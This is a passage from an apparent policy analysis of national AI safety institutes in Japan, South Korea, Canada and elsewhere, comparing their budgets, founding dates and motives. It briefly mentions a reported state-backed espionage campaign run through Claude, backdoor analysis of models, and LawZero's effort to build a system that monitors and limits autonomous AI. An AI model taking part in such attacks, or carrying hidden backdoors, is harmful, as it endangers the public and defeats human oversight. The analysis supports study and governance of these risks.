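Helping companies and protecting the public often require the same work. If the Korean institute finds that a start-up's chatbot leaks customers' data, and the start-up fixes the leak before launching in Germany, the company, its customers and the ministry all gain. Japan's institute published its testing software and test questions in September 2025 for anyone to use, so Japanese developers and consumer groups can both use them to check models.

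The aims of improving safety and helping domestic industry conflict when a company refuses to fix a flaw. The institute can then publish the finding and hurt a domestic firm, or keep quiet. Kim said in January 2025 that the results of his institute's evaluations of AI services would stay confidential. The British institute also keeps many of its findings confidential, but the secrecy means that outsiders can't check what the Korean institute does when a Korean firm is at fault. The Korean institute's best-known public result, on attacks that work only in Korean, came from two models built by Mistral and Google. An unflattering report on a model from LG or Naver would be the clearest evidence that the institute can put safety ahead of industry.

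Sceptics also have to explain why a government that wanted a stronger AI industry would choose a testing body. In July 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that domestic developers were each getting support worth roughly 500 to 735 AI chips. A model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which would cost about 3.5 trillion won, or US$2.37 billion (The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026)). Bae was still trying to persuade finance officials. A consulting service for companies is minor support by comparison, and any industrial case for it has to rest on foreign sales.

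The case is decent on that narrower ground. Foreign customers and regulators ask for evidence that a product is safe, and small firms may not know how to produce it. The extra sales from helping these firms stay in Korea, so they are the private part of a joint product in Cornes and Sandler's terms. It is harder to say whether Korea could get this benefit more cheaply, for example by paying private consultants to prepare firms for European rules. A public institute may have an advantage if foreign officials trust methods that they helped to develop in the Network, but nobody has shown that they do.

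"Industrial policy" is a fair description of much of what the Japanese and Korean institutes do, but those countries can still have a national interest in them, though a different one. If the description is accurate, the institutes should concentrate on products that domestic firms sell and on the rules of their export markets, and spend little on dangers that no customer asks about, such as a foreign model that helps to make biological weapons. The Japanese government's basic plan on AI, adopted in December 2025 under a law to promote AI, is partial evidence against this, because it calls for roughly doubling the institute's staff and for technical evaluation of AI models.

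### An answer to public worry

A government can also promote AI and reassure the public about it in the same speech. When South Korea's then science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the plan after a session of the Seoul summit in May 2024, he praised the innovation coming from OpenAI and Google and then said that "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks" (Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*). An institute is a convenient response to that anxiety because it sounds serious, companies have little to fear from it, and a minister can announce it long before it has to produce anything.

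Canada's institute is the strongest example for sceptics. The government promised C$50 million over five years, or about 25 cents per Canadian per year. A November 2024 briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared its minister to be asked how the institute would reduce the risks of adopting AI. The suggested answer was that it would advance knowledge of the risks, develop measures to reduce them, draw on Canada's AI researchers and work with institutes abroad. The answer did not include a specific danger or a date by which anything would be safer.

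Much of the money also goes to academics who were already there, through grants from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The government also planned to draw on the country's existing AI research institutes, which are Mila in Montréal, Toronto's Vector Institute and Edmonton's Amii. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the safety institute at Mila's offices, and Mila (2024) published praise from its own leaders. Valérie Pisano, Mila's president, said that many of its researchers "are already addressing these issues". Yoshua Bengio, its scientific director, said substantial investment in AI security research was vital.

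The praise came from likely recipients of the new money, and Pisano's remark raises the question of what that money would change. But praise after a decision doesn't show who asked for it. It is hard to find any public record of CIFAR, Mila or the other institutes lobbying for the Canadian institute. Bengio is the most likely influence, because after Bletchley he led the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and he had the prestige to get a minister's attention. Even if he did influence the decision, that would not prove self-interest, because he could believe the research was vital and also work where some of it would be done.

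Simmons and colleagues describe the same puzzle in Latin America, where economists trained at the University of Chicago became associated with free-market reform. The economists may have persuaded their governments, or the governments may have sent students to Chicago because they already wanted reform. The public evidence from Canada also fits two explanations. Researchers may have persuaded ministers that advanced AI was dangerous, or ministers may have used the researchers' reputation to look responsible.

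The reply is that a country should build on what it has. Canada has an unusually strong group of AI researchers, and through CIFAR it could start funding safety work without first hiring staff for a laboratory. The National Research Council's stream also lets the government choose projects, including cybersecurity work and tests with foreign institutes, which ordinary academic grants do not. One could test whether the CIFAR money has any effect by comparing what funded researchers published before and after their grants with what applicants who narrowly missed out published over the same period. If both groups were working on the same questions, the sceptic would be right about that part of the institute.

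### Whether small beginnings grow

An institute founded as a symbolic gesture may later do substantive work. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of international treaties on welfare rights, which many countries signed without the means to carry them out. Signing led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. They doubt that the other countries signed in bad faith and attribute their signing to the force of a new international norm. If the pattern carries over to AI, a symbolic institute in Canada or Japan has a fair chance of becoming a real one, while a poorer country might keep the title without ever hiring the staff. Kenya, which has a seat in the Network but no institute, appears to be an example. The analogy is loose, though, because a welfare treaty at least creates obligations that citizens can cite.

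South Korea's institute opened with eight people on loan from its parent research body and a plan to reach about 30. In October 2025 Kim said he would use a sharply higher budget to expand testing. Japan's institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. It says that limits on public pay make it hard to recruit, and that it struggles to act quickly because it answers to many ministries and partner bodies, each with its own rules on handling information. Doubling the staff will not fix the second problem, and a government that wanted only a symbol would have little reason to fix it.

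Kim now talks less about exports. In November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he argued that a state that has promised to become an AI society must give people somewhere to take the worries this creates, and that AI can harm even people who never use it (ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026)). A sceptic could call this more reassurance, but if the institute does take complaints from the public, it will have to answer them, and people will be able to see whether it does.

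## What budgets, timing and abstaining states reveal

A minister can claim any motive in a speech, but a motive that drives spending should affect how much a government spends, when it acts and what work it funds. The table sets out what to expect if each explanation were the main one. The predictions are rough, and some overlap.

| Main reason | Budget | Founding date | Work | Response to the incidents of 2026 |
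|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared global benefit, with free-riding | Smaller economies spend a smaller share | No pattern | Little, or repeats of British tests | Leave it to Britain and the US |
| Protection at home | Grows with population and AI use | After harm or a jump in capability | Tests of local languages and public services | More money, quickly |
| Testing foreign models | Near Britain's, whatever the country's size | When access becomes valuable | Closed models before release | More staff and more agreements with developers |
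| Influence over rules | Moderate and steady | Before others write the standards | Methods and draft standards | Push the institute's tests into new rules |
| Diplomatic standing | Just enough to qualify | Around summits | Joint exercises and meetings | Joint statements |
| Imitation | Similar to other countries' | Soon after Britain's | British functions on paper, little output | Do what the leaders do |
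| Help for industry | Small beside industrial subsidies | Alongside industrial plans | Guides and certificates for local firms | Reassure customers |

### What the institutes cost

The most useful official comparison comes from the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute. Officials wanted to show how far the institute had fallen behind, so the plan compares its staff and funding with those of its British and American counterparts. The table adds Canada's budget from the launch of its institute in 2024. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures for population and national output.

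| Institute | Money | Staff | Per resident | Per US$1 million of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million initial budget | Over 200, of whom 90 are specialists | US$1.90 | US$33 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Not known | 17 US cents a year | US$3.20 a year |
| Japan, fiscal 2024 | ¥380 million | 31, including people with other jobs | 2 US cents | 60 US cents |
| Japan, fiscal 2025 | ¥8.8 billion | 60 planned | 47 US cents | US$14 |
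| United States, 2024 | US$10 million | About 30 | 3 US cents | 34 US cents |

The British figure looks larger than it should because the Japanese officials don't say how many years the £100 million covers. If it were spread over five years, like Canada's money, it would come to about US$6.70 a year per million dollars of output, still twice the Canadian rate.

Among these four countries, the larger economies tend to spend smaller shares on their institutes, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if free-riding explained the budgets. In 2024 the United States, by far the largest economy, spent about a tenth of Canada's share, and Japan, whose economy is roughly twice the size of Canada's, spent about a fifth. A year later, a special budget put Japan well ahead of Canada. Four countries are too few for a proper test of the theory, and the budgets of Singapore, South Korea, Australia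 and India could change this pattern. The American figure also leaves out testing by other agencies and by developers, who do much of it.

A simpler explanation may be that an institute needs roughly the same number of staff in a big country as in a small one. The American and Japanese institutes each had about 30 people, and South Korea planned for about 30 when its institute opened, although the American economy is more than fifteen times the size of the Korean one. Each needs a director, some testers, and people to handle contracts and foreign visitors. A small country therefore spends more per resident on its institute, but this doesn't show that it cares more about AI safety. Governments may also have copied one another, since each could see what the others had done.

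Canada's position is harder to judge because its second pledge may or may not be additional money. The national strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, the same amount promised in 2024. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, lists it among the new commitments. Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer* reports at least C$2 billion in new investments, including C$50 million "to expand" the institute. The second sum is probably new, since money promised two years earlier would be an odd thing to call an expansion. But neither article gives a period for it or states that it adds to the first. If it does, and also runs for five years, Canada will spend C$20 million a year, or about US$6.50 per million of output, which is close to the low estimate for Britain. Federal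 spending estimates for the next few years should settle this, because additional money would raise the institute's annual budget well above C$10 million.

Canada's motives are easier to infer from one small payment than from its total spending. In July 2025 the Canadian institute put C$1 million into the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025) puts the whole fund at C$29 million, most of it from other donors such as Amazon Web Services. The payment is close to a pure contribution to a shared good. A government that cared only about the world's knowledge of AI safety would give more in this way, because London has the strongest team and a dollar probably buys more there. Canada sent London about 2 per cent of what it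 had budgeted for its own institute over five years, so it must value something about doing the work in Canada, whether expertise, control over the questions or jobs for Canadian researchers.

### Next to other AI spending

Canada's institute has been a small part of the government's AI spending from the start. According to the Government of Canada, the institute's C$50 million in 2024 was part of a C$2.4 billion package, or about 2 per cent. The 2026 pledges are larger, but the institute's share has hardly changed.

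| Recipient | Announced in 2026 | Federal money | Multiple of the institute's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | November | C$1.6 billion, for a stake in the company | 32 |
| Regional AI programme for business | October | C$500 million over five years | 10 |
| LawZero | September | C$150 million | 3 |
| Commercialising AI research | June | C$130 million | 2.6 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | June | C$50 million | 1 |

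The Cohere figure exaggerates the gap, because the government received shares it may one day sell. If it recovered all its money, the cost would be the interest, C$64 million a year at 4 per cent. That is still more than six times the C$10 million a year that Canada budgeted for the institute in 2024. Training models also costs much more than testing them, so a government that cared equally about both would spend far more on training. The ratio of 32 to one therefore doesn't show that Ottawa thinks safety is a thirty-second as important.

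Solomon told BetaKit that the government made the C$1.6 billion purchase to keep Cohere and its intellectual property in Canada, to give Canadians a share of the profits, and to have "a seat at the table". Supporters of the safety institute also use that last phrase. If the institute, which costs C$10 million a year, could get Canada a good enough seat, the minister would have less reason to cite one for the purchase. But he may have meant a seat among the companies and governments that decide who builds AI and where, and a safety institute gives Canada little influence over those decisions.

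LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor and limit other AI systems that act on their own. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero C$300 million, BetaKit reports, and Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* puts Canada's part at C$150 million. The grant counts against the view that Canada's safety spending is only a gesture to reassure voters, because a gesture could have cost less. But Ottawa gave LawZero's research three times as much as it pledged to its own testers, and Solomon praised the grant for strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". LawZero will build its computing infrastructure in Canada with Canadian data centre companies. The grant is a good example of a joint product because, if Scientist AI works, people everywhere will be safer, while the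 computers and many of the jobs stay in Canada.

Canadian businesses have adopted AI without waiting for the public to trust it, although the government claims that people must trust AI before they will use it. BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up* reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to over 19 per cent in 2026, while trust in AI continued to lag. The institute had published little in that period. Through the regional programme, the government also spends ten times as much on helping firms adopt AI directly as it pledged to the institute, which is supposed to encourage adoption by building trust.

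The gap is even wider in Japan. In June 2026 the industry ministry promised ¥387.3 billion for a domestic model to control robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). That is 44 times the institute's special budget, and News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that the scheme may grow to ¥1 trillion. The government's ordinary AI budget for fiscal 2026 allots only ¥1.1 billion of its ¥502.7 billion, about 0.2 per cent, to making AI trustworthy, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*.

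Most of Japan's money for trustworthy AI comes through supplementary budgets, which the government passes during the year for urgent needs. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* allocates ¥24 billion of ¥438 billion to trustworthy AI for fiscal 2025, including work to strengthen the institute. One-off money works for buying computers and software contracts, but an institute that wants to hire experts for ten years needs to know it can pay them. Members of Japan's ruling party have asked for a steady annual grant for this reason.

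South Korea's priorities look similar, judging by the sum its science minister sought for AI chips. These comparisons only partly support the industrial explanation. All three governments put industry first in their AI spending, but they could still have founded their institutes to make AI safer rather than to serve industry.

A country's general enthusiasm for AI may also explain some of the difference between institutes' budgets. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation by a Japanese Cabinet Office official, puts government spending on AI from 2019 to 2023 at US$12 billion in Canada and US$10 billion in Japan. Relative to output, Canada spent more than twice as much. It also budgeted about five times Japan's share of output for its first institute. Part of that gap probably reflects Canada's higher spending on AI in general rather than greater worry about the technology.

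### Founding around summits, expanding after shocks

The dates are better evidence than the totals, because a summit and an attack prompt governments to do different things.

| Date | Meeting or incident | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park | Britain and the United States announce institutes |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | | Japan announces and opens its institute |
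| May 2024 | Summit in Seoul | Singapore designates its institute; South Korea announces one |
| November 2024 | Network's first meeting, San Francisco | Canada launches its institute; South Korea opens its own |
| January to February 2025 | Summit in Paris | France and India announce institutes |
| November to December 2025 | Report of AI-run cyber espionage; Network meeting in San Diego | Australia announces an institute; Japan decides to double its staff |
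| April to July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview; US export order | Canada pledges C$50 million; Japan revises its AI plan |
| September to December 2026 | Medicare breach becomes public; attack on a Canadian export-control system | Australia plans a regulator; Japan announces a cyber package; Canada gives its institute C$2 million |

Seven states without a frontier developer founded or announced an institute between December 2023 and November 2025. Nine of those 24 months either included an AI summit or a Network meeting or came immediately before a month that did. Six of the seven institutes, all except Japan's, were founded or announced in those nine months, compared with the two or three expected if the dates had been random. The chance of six or more is about 1 in 75, but that figure overstates the strength of the evidence because the governments were watching each other and I could have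 drawn the window differently.

A summit gives ministers a deadline and an audience, so its date may explain when they announced an institute but not why they wanted one. Canada's government, for example, had already included the money in its 2024 budget, months before the launch. Still, announcing institutes around summits is what one would expect if governments wanted standing among allies or were copying them, and it doesn't fit well with wanting to protect people at home. No known AI accident preceded any of the first six foundings. Japan's AI Safety Institute presents its creation as following the Hiroshima Process and the British summit.

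Governments decided to expand after seeing what AI could do to computer networks, and this later spending went increasingly to security. Canada's C$2 million for cyber research is 4 per cent of its institute's original budget. When reporters asked Solomon whether the government's own cyber defences also needed more money, he did not answer directly, Global News reported. Japan's cyber package of November 2026 is worth US$63 million (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*), slightly more than its institute's whole special budget. The package pays for a team that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, a job that a safety institute might have hoped to do.

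### Why Japan expanded its institute

Japan is the best case for studying motive because its officials have been unusually frank. In the April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office admits that the country's AI safety institute has lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute has not analysed models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer people's opinions. It gave other countries, under its own name, a dataset that a national laboratory had prepared for making Japanese-language models safer. It also published under its own name a testing tool that it had paid NEC and other firms to develop. The officials conclude that, for lack of staff and money, the institute ended up producing only guides for companies.

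In its first two years, Japan's institute closely matched the sceptical predictions. It opened soon after Britain's, was tiny, and gave Japan something to bring to international meetings and Japanese firms guides to read. In July 2026 the work it listed was still mostly guides.

The Japanese government then decided to expand its institute. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that ministers refused to set numerical targets for AI use or investment because it was too early. They did set one for the institute's staff. Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet approved on 23 December, promises to double the staff immediately and names the British institute as the benchmark. Four days earlier, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a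 par with Britain". The April roadmap sets lower targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, while Britain is aiming for 300.

Anthropic announced Mythos four months after the decision, so Mythos can't explain it. An earlier shock may have contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run a spying campaign in which people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work. The Japanese officials summarise that report in an appendix to their plan. Mythos did speed up later policy changes. In July 2026 the cabinet revised its AI plan only months after adopting it, and called for a substantial expansion of the institute's abilities in cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The revised plan also aims to avoid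 depending too heavily on any one country or company.

Different parts of the Japanese government have justified this expansion in different ways:

- Takaichi cited growing public anxiety about AI and told officials to ensure AI security. In the same set of instructions she asked them to bring an AI summit to Japan as soon as possible.
- Her party wanted foreign developers to commission the institute to test frontier models before release.
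- The industry ministry wanted more private investment. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) argues that companies may hold back from AI if nobody can respond to incidents, and gives higher private investment as the intended result.
- The Cabinet Office listed three missions, covering the spread of trustworthy products, international standards that make Japanese industry more competitive, and the prevention of harm to lives, property and national security.

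A state can fund one institute for protection, access to models, standing, influence over rules and help for industry. It would be a mistake to look for the one real motive, since a coalition of ministries may have approved the money precisely because each could find its own reason in it. A budget total cannot show how much each reason mattered. To learn whether the funding would survive without a particular reason, researchers would need the minutes of the negotiations or a change of government.

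Staffing plans are slightly more informative than totals. In the April plan, officials expected other ministries to lend the institute 13 people, a number still under discussion. Five would work on guidelines and certification for sectors such as healthcare, robotics and finance, three on AI security, three on administration, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on a survey of how people use AI. This suggests that helping industries use AI safely was the largest task and diplomacy a minor one. One participant in the consultations worried that there was no forum for deciding Japan's position in international talks, which would be a strange gap if the main purpose were to improve Japan's standing abroad.

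The longer-term roadmap puts more weight on testing. It includes evaluations of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and tests of new products from companies that have signed agreements with the institute. If the institute does this work by fiscal 2028, Japan will have moved it from mostly writing guides to testing models for dangerous abilities. If it is still mostly publishing guides by then, the industrial explanation will look much stronger.

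### States without an institute

The natural comparison group is the nine jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that have no evaluation body. By elimination, these are Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Schwab and colleagues found no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in Peru, South Africa, Taiwan or Switzerland, yet they count Switzerland among the jurisdictions with a safety or evaluation institute. These findings can both be true if the Swiss body studies AI more broadly, but then Switzerland is not a clear case of either abstaining or taking part.

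Poverty could explain why Nigeria or Peru has no institute, but Israel, Taiwan and the Emirates are rich and have none either. They also have strong engineers, and their citizens use the same foreign models as Canadians do. Taiwan has good reasons to worry about how models treat its language and politics. If protecting people at home were a compelling enough reason by itself, these three would be among the first to build an institute. Israel and Taiwan may test models in secret, since defence and national security matter a great deal there and Schwab and colleagues left them out.

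Several of the nine states without an institute protect people by other means. Brazil has more binding provisions on AI than almost any other jurisdiction in the sample, and its courts must have their own AI systems audited. The Emirates' central bank expects financial firms to have outside experts review their AI suppliers every year. In 2026 Taiwan gave its sectoral authorities a standing duty to classify AI risks. A government can therefore try to protect people without an institute, though perhaps less well.

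Taiwan and the Emirates have ambitious technology policies but no AI safety institute, which is also evidence against a simple industrial explanation. But Taiwan's largest firms sell chips, and chip buyers do not ask for safety reports on chatbots. Helping industry is a reason to found an institute mainly for countries such as Japan and South Korea, whose companies hope to sell AI products abroad.

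Among the states in the sample, signing the Statement of Intent in Seoul is the best predictor of having an institute. Nine signatories are in the sample: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

| | Has an evaluation body in 2026 | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | 9 | 0 |
| Did not sign | 2 | 9 |

The two exceptions are India and Switzerland. The table makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it counts Germany's doubtful institute and because Britain, Japan and Singapore had already decided to have one when they signed. But Australia, France and South Korea founded their institutes after signing. Signing may have committed them to this, or they may have signed because they already intended to do it. Either way, belonging to a particular group of allies separates the two sets of states better than wealth does, which supports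 the explanations based on standing and imitation.

The Paris Call shows the limits of that conclusion. Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and it is unclear whether any of them has a public team that tests advanced models. Finland and the Netherlands need one less because the EU's AI Office acts on behalf of every member state. A Finnish government that relies on the office avoids the work of running its own team, but it also helps pay for the office through the EU budget. Norway and Bahrain are outside the EU, but their leaders still joined the Call.

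Governments rarely announce a decision not to create something, and none of these seems to have published its reasons. Some may have considered an institute and rejected it, while others may never have discussed one. Only a considered rejection would show that a government thought the benefits too small. A government can also fund AI safety heavily without having much of an institute. Germany barely has one, but its part of the LawZero grant is about C$150 million, three times what Canada budgeted for its own institute over five years.
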